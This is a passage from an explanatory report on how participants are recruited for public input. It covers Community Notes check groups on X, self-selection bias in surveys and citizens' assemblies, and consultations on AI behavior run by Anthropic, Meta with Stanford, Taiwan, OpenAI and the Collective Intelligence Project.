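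According to *Needs Your Help ranking*, a page of the Community Notes guide, X notifies a random selection of contributors about notes that need ratings, leaving out the note's author and anyone who has already rated it. The contributors who respond form a check group. An organized campaign can send its members to a particular note, but it can't choose whom X notifies.

Suppose that X calculates one intercept from the usual ratings and another from the check group's ratings, and withholds a note if the check group's intercept is below 0.30. Suppose also that enough people in the check group have rated each note.

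| Usual intercept | Check-group intercept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.28 | X withholds the note |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | The note stays Helpful |

The note in the second row stays because its check-group intercept of 0.35 is above 0.30, even though its score fell by more (0.20 against 0.17). An intercept of 0.35 would be too low to publish a note under the usual threshold of 0.40.

A lower cut-off for the check group makes sense because small samples are noisy. A note that 72% of contributors like has an intercept of about 0.42 when viewpoint plays no part. It would score below 0.30 in the check group only if less than 60% of raters there approved of it, which happens by chance about 12% of the time with ten raters and about 5% with 30. A cut-off of 0.40 would wrongly withhold many more good notes. Small-sample noise is also why X requires a minimum number of check-group ratings before it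 applies the rule.

The check group is random only among contributors. X can't alert someone who never applied, so the conservatives who distrust newspapers and the farmers in the earlier examples are as scarce in the check group as in the rest of the pool. Contributors can also limit how many alerts they get, and may ignore them. People who have blocked a post's author aren't eligible for alerts about that post, so the group will tend to lack the author's strongest opponents. A probability sample of users would have to reach people in all these groups.

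X also sends alerts about only some notes, favoring recent posts that it expects to get many likes and reposts, notes by writers with a good record, and notes that early raters liked. During an experiment described in the guide, notes containing words such as "spam" and "scam" had a lower chance of appearing, because contributors had complained that there were too many. Notes that few randomly chosen people have rated can't be checked in this way, even if their other raters were one-sided.

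The check can withhold a note that volunteers approved, but it can't publish one that they rejected or left undecided. It may therefore reduce pollution, but it can't reduce suppression, which was above 40% in all the realistic simulations. It also couldn't restore a note that Telegram channels had asked their subscribers to vote down. A check that could also approve notes would apply to far more of them, since most notes never become Helpful. But it would need larger samples, because a mistake would show the public a bad note.

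### Asking people outside the pool

Surveys of ordinary users are a better test of whether the pool's choices suit people outside it. In the main example, Twitter's survey of December 2021, both Republicans and Democrats favored the notes that bridging selected. The program had only a few thousand contributors at the time, so nearly all the respondents must have come from outside it. A small, self-selected pool had therefore picked notes that appealed to a wider group on both sides, which is the strongest evidence that bridging can partly make up for an unrepresentative pool.

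This evidence covers only Twitter users who were willing to answer a survey. Comparing respondents who saw different notes is a fair way to tell which notes worked better on them, but it doesn't make them typical. The pool has also grown a great deal since then, so the result may no longer hold.

A survey of published notes can't show which notes the algorithm wrongly held back. To find those, X would have to show a random sample of users some notes that stayed at Needs More Ratings and ask whether they were helpful. If most people in both parties approved of many of them, the contributors would be more divided than the users they represent. X has come close to such a test with its experimental Gaussian model, which Community Notes says could publish many more helpful notes. X initially showed the additional notes to a random test group to gather feedback.

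## How does random selection work, and what bias remains?

X picks its check group at random, but only from people who have already joined Community Notes. Organizers who want to hear from everyone else can use random selection to find people who would never have applied, but they still have to persuade them to answer. Most of the remaining bias comes from the people who decline.

### Three ways to recruit

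In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of being invited. The simplest kind uses a computer to pick, say, 1,000 names at random from a list of everyone. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng compares this to tasting soup in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018). If the soup is well stirred, a spoonful is enough, whatever the size of the pot. If all 1,000 people answer, the result will be within about three percentage points of the truth 95% of the time, whether the population is a city or a whole country.

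A company that runs a quota panel works without such a list. It picks from people who signed up to answer surveys, often for money, until the panel has the same shares of women, graduates or pensioners as the population. This is quick and cheap, but it matches the population only on the traits the company chose. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) documents bias that remained after matching in a poll for the 2024 US presidential election.

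Sortition selects people by lottery in two stages. Organizers first invite thousands of randomly chosen people, and those who accept form a pool. A second lottery then picks a panel from the pool, with quotas that match the population. The panel, often called a citizens' assembly, hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Two Irish assemblies led to the legalization of same-sex marriage and abortion, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021). The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, counted 716 deliberative processes in 28 of its members between 1979 and 2023 (*Citizen participation and deliberation*).

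| Method | Whom organizers ask | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Probability sample | People drawn at random from the population | A nearly complete list, working contact details, money for reminders |
| Quota panel | People who signed up for surveys | A large panel, and population figures for each chosen trait |
| Sortition | Thousands drawn at random, then a lottery among those who accept | A list, contact details, population figures, and money for letters and meetings |

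Complete lists of the population are rare. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, point out that even official registers may lack immigrants, homeless people, residents of informal settlements and non-voters. In Germany, municipalities hold the population registers, so organizers have to decide how many invitation letters each town should get. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) addresses this problem. French organizers dial random phone numbers instead of using registers.

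Most panels are also too small to serve as opinion polls. Spada and Peixoto found a median of 40 members in the OECD's data. If 60% of the public favors a policy, support in a random group of 40 could easily be anywhere from 45% to 75%. Deliberation adds more variation because members influence one another, and a second panel on the same question might reach a different conclusion. Spada and Peixoto argue that organizers would have to run several panels in parallel to average out this variation, which is hard when each panel drafts its own proposals.

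### Why more volunteers don't help

It seems natural to expect that a huge pool of volunteers would beat a small random sample. Meng showed how little size helps by proving that the error of any survey average is the product of three numbers:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that answers, and σ is the standard deviation of opinions in the population, which is at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. The important number is ρ, the correlation between answering and holding the opinion, which is zero if supporters and opponents are equally likely to answer. If people answer truthfully, the equation is exact, whatever their reasons for taking part.

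A random sample of m people typically misses by about σ/√m. Setting this equal to the error above and solving for m gives the number of random respondents that a self-selected pool is worth:

effective sample size ≈ (f / (1 − f)) / ρ²

Suppose 10 million people are evenly split on a proposal, and 1.1% of supporters but 0.9% of opponents volunteer their views. That makes 55,000 supporters and 45,000 opponents. The share who answer is 0.01, and ρ, the correlation between supporting the proposal and answering, is also about 0.01. The equivalent random sample is (0.01 / 0.99) / 0.0001, so the 100,000 volunteers estimate support about as accurately as 100 random respondents would.

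A pollster who mistook the volunteers for a random sample would report 55% support with a margin of error of 0.3 points, when the true figure is 50%. A random sample of 100 would also typically miss by about five points, but its margin of error would be about ten points, so readers would know to be careful. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

Recruiting more people in the same way doesn't make the result more accurate. If the program grew to a million volunteers because 11% of supporters and 9% of opponents joined, the result would still be 55%, and it would still be only about as accurate as a random sample of 100. Under random sampling, ρ is typically about 1 divided by the square root of the population, or 0.0003 for 10 million people. That is about 30 times smaller than in the original example, and few self-selected pools could match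 it except by luck.

Meng applied the formula to the 2016 US presidential election. From a large survey, he estimated that the correlation between taking part and reporting a vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

He could estimate ρ only because the election later revealed the truth. The answers contain no direct information about people who didn't take part, so there is usually no way to measure ρ for a consultation on a question that nobody votes on. Within the same pool, ρ can also be near zero for one question and large for another. Pollsters often publish a different kind of "effective sample size". *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that this kind allows for uneven weights but not for the selection bias that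 remains after weighting.

The formula applies to the approval rate within each camp, though not to a note's intercept, which isn't a simple average. For the earlier note that linked to a national newspaper, 69% of conservative contributors approved, compared with 41% of conservative users. A random sample of three conservative users would typically miss by about 28 points, the same as this gap. On this question, the contributors' approval rate would therefore be about as accurate as that sample's, whether X had admitted a hundred contributors or a million.

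### The vaccine surveys

The COVID-19 vaccination campaign gave researchers a rare chance to check big surveys against actual vaccination records. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three online surveys of American adults with records from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency.

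| Survey | Responses | How it found people | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Random samples of active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 per wave | Texts and emails to randomly chosen households | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 per wave | Online panel recruited by mail to random addresses | 4.2 points |

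Both large surveys overestimated how many people had received a first vaccine dose. In April, the estimate from 250,000 weekly responses by Facebook users was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. The smallest survey did best, and its confidence intervals included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Its recruiters took more care, for example by giving tablets and internet access to panel members who had neither. Small surveys aren't always accurate, though. Two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys that the researchers checked missed the official figure.

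The Household Pulse is the most instructive case because it started from a random draw. It could contact only the roughly 81% of households for which the Census Bureau had a phone number or email address, and most people it contacted didn't reply. In one wave in March, only 14% of respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of adults. The bureau weighted the responses to correct for differences in education and race, but the survey still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May. Within each group, vaccinated people were apparently more likely to answer.

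*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of the paper, defended the Facebook survey. It argued that the survey was meant to spot local trends quickly, which takes a large sample, and that Meng's measure also picks up errors unrelated to sampling, such as people answering wrongly. Bradley and colleagues found that the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, so its trends were wrong too. The defense is reasonable for a system that looks for sudden local outbreaks, but much weaker for a consultation, which is usually meant to measure what share of the public holds a view.

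German surveys had similar problems. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 of them against vaccination records for adults under 60 and found a median error of 9.8 percentage points. Of the 29 with a statistically significant error, 24 overestimated the vaccination rate.

### A lottery with 10,000 invitations

Quotas can correct for some groups being more willing than others to accept an invitation, if the organizers know which groups those are. Suppose they send 10,000 random invitations for a panel of 100. Graduates are 40% of the population and accept 6% of the time, while everyone else accepts 2% of the time.

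| | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Volunteers | 240 | 120 |
| Seats under the quotas | 40 | 60 |
| A volunteer's chance of a seat | 16.7% | 50% |
| An invitee's chance of a seat | 1% | 1% |

Without quotas, about 67 of the 100 seats would go to graduates. Quotas limit graduates to exactly 40 seats and give every invited person, graduate or not, the same 1% chance of ending up on the panel.

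The quotas don't correct for other differences between people who accept and people who refuse. Suppose that half of each group trusts the government to listen to the public, and that these people accept three times as often as the rest. The 240 graduate volunteers would then include 180 who trust the government and 60 who don't, and the other 120 would split 90 to 30. The lottery would seat about 75 people who trust the government and 25 who don't, although the public is evenly divided. An invitee who trusts the government would have a 1.5% chance of a seat and one who doesn't would have a 0.5% chance, compared with an average of 1%.

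Organizers could add a quota for trust, but only if they thought of it, could ask volunteers about it and knew the true share in the population. The number of seats also limits how many combinations of traits a panel can include. Spada and Peixoto calculate that with four traits of five categories each, plus gender, a panel would need at least 1,250 members to cover every combination. Smaller panels can still meet separate quotas for each trait, but may have enough young people and enough rural people without any young rural ones.

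Random invitations still have an advantage over open calls. Bradley and colleagues explain that if bias enters only after a random draw, the resulting error depends on the number of people invited instead of the size of the whole population. With a correlation of 0.01 between volunteering and opinion, 100,000 volunteers from a population of 10 million provide only as much information as about 100 randomly sampled people. If 360 of 10,000 random invitees volunteer, the same correlation would cause an error of about 2.6 percentage points, roughly what chance alone would produce in a random sample of 360. But refusals can depend much more strongly on opinion. In the trust example, the correlation is about 0.1, and the 360 volunteers provide about as much information on that question as four randomly sampled people.

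### Quotas against equal chances

Lotteries are used partly because they give everyone the same chance. Quotas make the chances unequal, because people from groups that are underrepresented among volunteers must be selected at a higher rate. In the example, volunteers without a degree were three times as likely to get a seat as graduates.

Flanigan and colleagues asked how equal volunteers' chances of selection can be while the panel still meets its quotas. They examined LEGACY, a method the Sortition Foundation in the UK had used. It picks volunteers one at a time and avoids choices that seem likely to break a quota later. LEGACY usually finds a valid panel but doesn't control anyone's chance of selection. In one assembly, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance was 6.4%, but LEGACY gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less.

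Their own method, LEXIMIN, builds a set of panels that all meet the quotas and assigns each panel a probability. It sets these probabilities to make the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as high as possible, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on. Finally, it draws one panel using these probabilities. In the same assembly, the lowest chance rose to 2.6%. Across ten assemblies, LEXIMIN's lowest chance was between 26% and 65% of what each volunteer would have had without quotas.

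People with several overrepresented traits had the lowest chances of selection under LEGACY. They are also more likely to volunteer, but Flanigan and colleagues concluded that this does not make the difference fair. In the example, unequal chances among volunteers gave invitees equal chances, but they found that the median gap between the average and the lowest chance was more than a hundredfold. Those people would have to volunteer a hundred times as often as others to make up for it, which is impossible when 2–5% of people typically accept.

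The argument does show that giving every volunteer an equal chance is a different goal from giving every citizen an equal chance. If the organizers in the example gave all 360 volunteers the same chance, an invited graduate would be three times as likely to serve as anyone else.

De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, point out that LEXIMIN's lottery chooses among only a few panels, so one volunteer's selection can depend heavily on another's. They propose choosing with equal probability among all panels that meet the quotas. This is equivalent to drawing names from the pool at random and starting again until a draw meets every quota, but their algorithm is much faster. It could do this for 78 of 86 real lotteries. It gave volunteers less equal chances of selection than LEXIMIN but more equal chances than LEGACY.

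They also removed one set of quotas, such as those for age, and checked how often the panels still met them. Panels chosen by their method met the removed quotas more often than panels chosen by LEXIMIN and similar algorithms. This suggests their method balances panels better on traits that organizers forgot to include, but no algorithm can select people who never entered the pool.

Quotas also give volunteers a reason to lie. A graduate in the example could triple their chance of a seat by claiming not to have a degree. Spada and Peixoto note that better algorithms can reduce this incentive but not eliminate it.

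Organizers can make the draw easy to check. For an assembly in Michigan, they converted LEXIMIN's result into 1,000 numbered panels and drew the three digits of the winning number from lottery machines. Volunteers could verify their chances by counting how many of the panels included them. Applicants to Community Notes can't check X's lottery this way.

### How many people accept

Most people refuse or ignore the invitation. Spada and Peixoto found a median acceptance rate of 4% across 343 processes in the OECD's data, and nine in ten processes had rates below 11%. For a Brussels panel on mobility, organizers invited 8,000 residents, 377 (4.7%) accepted and 40 got a seat, according to a summary on the research blog The Living Library.

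Acceptance rates aren't always comparable, because organizers count acceptance differently. For the UK's Citizens' Assembly on Brexit in 2017, organizers contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 expressed interest and 1,155 agreed to enter the pool from which the panel came. The rate is 55% if it counts everyone who expressed interest and 23% if it counts only those who entered the pool.

The evidence is mixed on whether more people will accept invitations once assemblies become a familiar part of politics, as some practitioners expect. Two assemblies in Ireland, which has held them for years, had acceptance rates of 10% and 7.5%, and one in Belgium had 3%. The highest rates Spada and Peixoto compare were 44% in Georgia and 17.5% in Bologna, and neither Georgia nor Italy had much experience with assemblies. Higher pay might help, but it could also introduce new biases, and Spada and Peixoto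 call for research on this.

### Who refuses

A low acceptance rate biases a sample only when people's reasons for refusing are related to their opinions. Otherwise, the 4% who accepted would be as good as a random sample of the same size. The vaccine surveys show how large the error can be when the reasons are related.

College graduates are usually overrepresented in the volunteer pools that Flanigan and colleagues describe. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) reports that pools are usually "highly self-selected" on ideology as well as demographics.

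Less is known about why people refuse. Spada and Peixoto cite a 2017 study by Vincent Jacquet, one of the few on the subject, which found six reasons:

- People concentrate on their private lives.
- They doubt their own ability to take part in politics.
- They dislike public meetings.
- They have other commitments at the time.
- They feel alienated from politics.
- They expect the panel to have no impact.

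A scheduling conflict may have little to do with someone's opinions, although it probably affects shift workers and parents more than others. Political alienation is a bigger source of bias, especially if the panel has to decide how far to trust an institution or company. Organizers can use census figures to set a quota for age, but the census doesn't measure whether people think politicians listen to them.

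Making service compulsory wouldn't necessarily solve this. Jury duty in the United States is mandatory, yet juries often overrepresent white, older and more educated people, according to research that Spada and Peixoto cite.

Organizers can also allow for bias when they count votes. Several guides recommend that a panel adopt a proposal only if about 80% of members support it, so that a majority of the public would still agree even if the panel overstated public support by almost 30 points. In the trust example, a proposal that only the 75 trusting members favored would fall short. But the rule also lets 21 members block a proposal that most of the public wants, so it protects the status quo better than it corrects for who declined to take part.

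## How have public consultations on AI behavior recruited people?

None of the five consultations in the table drew a pure probability sample. Taiwan's came closest, because its organizers texted random phone numbers before choosing a panel. Most of the others recruited people who had already signed up to answer surveys, and matched or weighted them to the population on a few traits. Organizers often call such samples "representative", but the word means little unless they also explain which traits they matched and whom they left out.

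| Consultation | Whom organizers could reach | Took part | Main condition for joining | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | US adults available to a survey company | 1,002 | Follow news about generative AI | Quota panel |
| Meta and Stanford, 2023 | YouGov panel members in four countries | 1,545 | Want to join an online discussion | Quota panel, then weighting |
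| Taiwan, 2024 | Random mobile numbers | 447 | Reply to a text message | Lottery with quotas, plus hand-picked professionals |
| OpenAI, 2025 | People in 19 countries | About 1,000 | Read English | Screened pool, no random draw described |
| Global Dialogues | Members of the Prolific panel | About 1,000 per round | Belong to the panel | Apparently a quota panel |

### Only people who follow AI

In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-governmental organization, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. A constitution is a list of principles that Anthropic uses in training, when a model judges which of two answers better fits a principle.

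According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the project team considered recruiting through social media ads, opinion articles, its own contacts and groups such as Black in AI. Those routes would probably have favored people who already cared about the subject, so the team hired PureSpectrum, a survey company, to find adults who matched the US population on age, gender, income and geography. The team couldn't match participants on race because it depended on PureSpectrum's demographic data (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024).

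The team also used two screening questions to admit only applicants who said they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news articles about it in the past four months. In pilots without these questions, it had received confused, off-topic and spammy statements.

The researchers assumed that the screen wouldn't bias the sample much, because a March 2023 Pew survey had found that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But the screen was much stricter than that, since it required people to have read about generative AI and talked about it at home. The sample could meet every age and income quota and still leave out nearly everyone who paid no attention to AI. Anthropic's account doesn't include the number of people it turned away.

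The team applied this screen before anyone voted, so nobody lost their vote for disagreeing with the rest, as raters can under the Rater Helpfulness Score. The team later removed some participants it considered invalid, which may explain why the paper's chart of opinion groups contains 1,094 people while the paper counts only 1,002 participants.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote Agree, Disagree or Pass on short statements and can add their own. The team supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution.

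It also changed Polis so that people had to vote on 30 statements before adding one, which reduced duplicate and nonsensical statements. Community Notes also makes people rate notes before they can write them, but it requires their ratings to match the notes' eventual outcomes, which Polis did not.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated them on its own, using criteria the partners had set in advance, and kept 275, about a quarter. It removed or merged the rest because they were duplicates, hateful, nonsensical, off-topic, badly worded or technically infeasible.

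Some of these decisions removed substantive views. The moderators dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. But the participant who wrote it had expressed a view about what an AI system should do, and other participants might have strongly disagreed with it.

The team then had to decide which of the 275 statements had enough support. Polis had sorted voters into two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people, according to how they voted. The researchers scored each statement by its group-aware consensus, which with two groups is:

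consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 86% of all voters agree, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.67. A statement that 86% of each group supports has the same overall approval but scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution. As with bridging, the larger group can't get a statement adopted alone.

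The researchers based the cut-off on the length of Anthropic's constitution, not on a view about how much agreement is enough. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that document and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 as well. They did this to make training more likely to work and the two constitutions easier to compare. If Anthropic's constitution had contained half as many ideas, the public one would have too, and the cut-off would have been higher.

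According to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023), the public constitution had 75 principles after the team merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own. About half of the concepts overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

The process filtered out the main disagreements. The starting statements included one that the AI should put the common good above individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the constitution included neither. Huang and colleagues took the generally low polarization as a sign that participation in AI development could overcome partisan divides. That seems optimistic, since many statements were easy to accept, such as that the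 AI should tell the truth, and everyone who voted had passed the screen.

To test the result, the researchers trained two small models that were identical except for the constitution. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test of stereotypes in nine social categories, and did about as well as the other model in language and math. Its answers to opinion-survey questions were two to three percentage points further from those of Americans of every political leaning. The researchers think this was because it more often declined to give an opinion, as principles about impartiality would encourage.

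These were research models. When Anthropic published the results, Claude itself still relied on a constitution that employees had put together.

### Comparing volunteers with other volunteers

Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team to consult people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States in October 2023. They used Deliberative Polling, in which participants answer a survey, read arguments for and against each proposal, discuss them in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again.

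The polling company YouGov recruited from its own panels, which people join by choice. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report how the numbers shrank:

| Stage | People | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov interviewed | 16,344 | |
| Expressed interest in the forum | 5,476 | 34% |
| Received an invitation | 3,974 | 73% |
| Took part | 1,545 | 39% |

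The other 1,502 interested people formed a control group, which answered the surveys without joining the discussions. If the organizers had invited all the interested people, the same turnout would have produced about 2,130 participants. So roughly 13% of people already willing to answer surveys were also willing and able to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

The report nevertheless calls the participants "highly representative" and says the results apply to each country's general population. Its two main grounds are weighting and a comparison with the control group. *Navigating the Future of AI*, from Stanford CDDRL, the research center that houses the lab, refers to "scientific samples".

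YouGov weighted people by age, gender and education, and in the US also by race. In Brazil, only 26 participants (7.7%) had no more than primary education. Weighting raised their share to 21.7%, so each counted nearly three times as much as the average participant. This corrected the sample's education mix, but if the 26 differed from other Brazilians with little schooling, perhaps by being more at ease with video calls, it also magnified the effect of that difference on the results.

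The control group can't answer the question either, because its members had also said they were interested in the forum. Comparing them with participants can show whether the people who turned up differed from other interested people, but not whether interested people differed from everyone else. A better test would compare the 5,476 people who were interested with the 10,868 who weren't, if the first survey asked both groups about chatbots.

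Even on the easier test, participants in Germany differed from the control group, giving significantly different ratings to 13 of 36 proposals before the discussions. Chance alone would produce about two such differences at the usual 5% level, and the other countries had roughly that many (three in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the US). The largest German gap was over letting informed users do whatever they like with chatbots, including having romantic relationships. Participants rated this 3.77 out of 10 and the control group 4.83. Chang and colleagues consider the gaps small because the two groups were on the same side of the scale on each proposal.

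The participants' experience with AI is probably a bigger concern. Before the event, 59.5% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. In the Pew survey that Huang and colleagues cite, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT seven months earlier. Use had surely grown by October, but probably not to 59.5%. The weights didn't adjust for chatbot use, and American users were 20–30 percentage points more favorable than non-users to letting people use chatbots however they like, so the American results probably overstate public support for that freedom.

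On the first survey, participants opposed making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling the user, with average ratings between 2.76 and 3.94 in the four countries. If the user knew, the averages were between 5.38 and 6.14. After the discussions, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact was 4 to 9 percentage points higher in each country.

Meta published the results for other companies, researchers and governments to use, according to Broxmeyer (2024), *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*. It promised another forum in more countries and held it in October 2024. That forum was about how AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, should personalize what they do, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. An unofficial copy of Meta's *Community Forums*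 page lists 887 participants in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

### Texting 200,000 phone numbers

Taiwan's digital ministry sent 200,000 text messages in March 2024 to invite people to an online assembly. The organizers sent them to randomly generated mobile numbers through the government's official 111 messaging service, according to *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024). The assembly discussed how large platforms should use AI to keep information trustworthy. This topic is broader than how a chatbot should behave, but the proposals included which sources generative AI should cite.

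The organizers received 1,760 valid replies, or 0.9% of the messages sent, well below the 4% typical of citizens' assemblies. They then chose people to match the population by gender, age and place of residence. Of the 447 people who attended, 436 completed everything. This was essentially sortition, although the organizers also set out to recruit about 50 digital professionals through companies and online networks. It isn't clear how many of the 447 were recruited this way.

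The organizers knew that an online event about AI might attract an unrepresentative mix of people, so they set a target based on computer and internet use at work. A national study had found that 53.6% of employees needed a computer or the internet for their jobs, and the panel was supposed to match that share. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* reports that 404 of the 436 people who finished, or 92.7%, needed a computer or the internet for their jobs.

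The digital professionals don't explain this gap. Without the 104 participants who did digital work, at least 300 of the remaining 332 (90%) still needed a computer or the internet at work. Only 32 people in the whole assembly didn't, although nearly half of Taiwan's employees don't. Of all participants, 88.3% had a college degree or higher. The sample had included people from Kinmen and Matsu, two island groups close to the Chinese coast, but nobody from there took part.

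Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs weighted the answers by gender, age and region, which didn't directly correct for education or computer use. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, has since described the panel as "statistically the same as the wider polity". After weighting, that is a fair description of the panel's age and gender, but not of its members' occupations.

Most proposals had the support of more than 80% of participants both before and after the discussions. The main exception was a proposal to make platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyze content, for which support fell from 83.1% to 55.6%. An ordinary survey would have shown strong support for a measure that many people doubted after hearing the arguments. Without a control group, though, it is hard to rule out other causes of the drop, such as how the briefing materials presented the issue.

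The ministry discussed the issues with international technology companies on 17 April and says they were willing to submit their language models to Taiwan's AI evaluation center. It also linked the assembly to a draft anti-fraud law, which would require online ads to disclose deepfakes of people.

Tang says that over 85% of the panel were happy with a package of policies, the rest could live with it, and "it became law". The ministry's report gives separate figures for each proposal, ranging from 55.6% to 90.1%, and says only that the assembly was in line with a bill the cabinet had recently drafted. The assembly may have helped the bill pass, but the report doesn't show that the law came from it.

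### Ranking answers for OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked people to judge chatbot answers instead of general rules. It wanted to know whether the public agreed with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part. About a third lived in the US, leaving an average of about 37 people in each of the other 18 countries. Participants had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI describes the group as diverse but does not claim that it was representative, and acknowledges that the English requirement and other criteria caused selection bias.

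OpenAI already knew that people who are rarely online are hard to reach. It had paid outside teams to try out ways of gathering public input, and those teams had struggled to recruit across the digital divide.

Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained why. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and compared the two rankings.

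People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If this figure is the share of answer pairs that people and the model ranked in the same order, random rankings would agree 50% of the time, so the match was good but far from complete. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness. People and the model disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The result also depends on how the model read the Spec, which leaves a lot open to interpretation.

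OpenAI used two methods to look for changes to the Spec that would close the largest gaps. In the first, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they improved agreement with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed some points that the automated method missed, for example that people would want a chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent.

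The strictest filtering came after the public had given its input, when staff weighed each proposal against safety policy, existing product plans and risks that a single conversation can't reveal, such as mass political manipulation. They adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected the rest. They were less likely to adopt proposals that affected the highest-ranking rules in the Spec.

Staff also focused on preferences that participants shared, and didn't ask them whether the final wording reflected what they meant. OpenAI lists both as limitations. Still, the participants' answers led to planned changes in a document that governs a widely used product, a more direct effect than the Anthropic project had.

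### A thousand people from seventy countries

The Collective Intelligence Project has also tried to make consultation routine. In its Global Dialogues, people spend 15 to 60 minutes online answering questions about AI and responding to one another's views, according to the project's *Global Dialogues*. The recruitment service Prolific supplies the participants, and the company Remesh provides the discussion platform.

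Prolific says that each round, held every two months, includes a "global representative sample" of 1,000 people from over 70 countries. An even split would be about 14 people per country, too few for reliable conclusions about most of them. Matching the sample to the world's population on a few traits might still give a reasonable global average, but only of people who are online and willing to join a research panel.

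Agnew, the project's research director, reports that nearly one in five people think a romantic relationship with an AI is acceptable, and that more than one in ten would consider one themselves if AI became advanced enough. She presents these figures as the views of the global public. If panel members use chatbots more than other people do, the true figures are probably lower, because chatbot users in Meta's American sample were much more open to such relationships than non-users.

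The project aims to influence both AI models and policy, and it has opened its data to others. According to OpenAI's *Democratizing AI*, more than 400 people from over 30 countries registered for a competition to turn the answers into charts, insights and benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Developers could use such benchmarks to check whether their models respect participants' stated preferences, but they would decide whether to use the competition data in a product.

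## Which way of recruiting suits a consultation on AI behavior?

Volunteers are a good source of proposals for how an AI system should behave, but a random sample gives a better measure of how many people support each proposal. An admission rule like the one on Community Notes selects persistent volunteers and works best on questions with right answers. Many questions about AI behavior have no right answer, so a rule that rewards agreement can exclude people for holding unusual values.

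| | Open volunteering | Community Notes gate | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of taking part | No: only people who hear of it and want to join | No: they also need a good record | Equal chance of an invitation, but some people are likelier to accept |
| Effort and skill | Varies widely | Tested by past agreement | Varies, but organizers can brief people |
| Resistance to organized groups and fake accounts | Weak | Moderate: phone checks, a waiting period, a record | Strong: people can't invite themselves |
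| Cost | Low | Low once the software exists | Invitations, payments, often facilitators |
| Speed | Days | Days, once members have a record | Weeks or months |
| Reach across countries without a population list | Easy but uneven | Easy but uneven | Hard |

Random selection limits organized groups but doesn't exclude them. Suppose 1% of a population belongs to a campaign about AI, and 20% of campaigners accept an invitation, compared with 4% of everyone else. Campaigners would make up about 5% of those who accept. If every campaigner accepted, they would make up about 20%.

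Speed matters less in a consultation on AI behavior than on X. ISD, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found a median lag of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a Helpful note, although most views come in the first hours. A company revising a chatbot's rules can usually wait a few weeks. Taiwan's ministry held talks with technology companies less than two months after sending its invitations.

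Reaching people worldwide is a bigger problem, because no list covers the world's population. Organizers can text random phone numbers, as Taiwan did, but doing this in every country requires translators and local knowledge. AI companies have lists of their own users and could invite some at random, but that sample would represent only users. The Facebook vaccine survey shows how much such a sample's answers can differ from the whole population's.

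### The case for a gate

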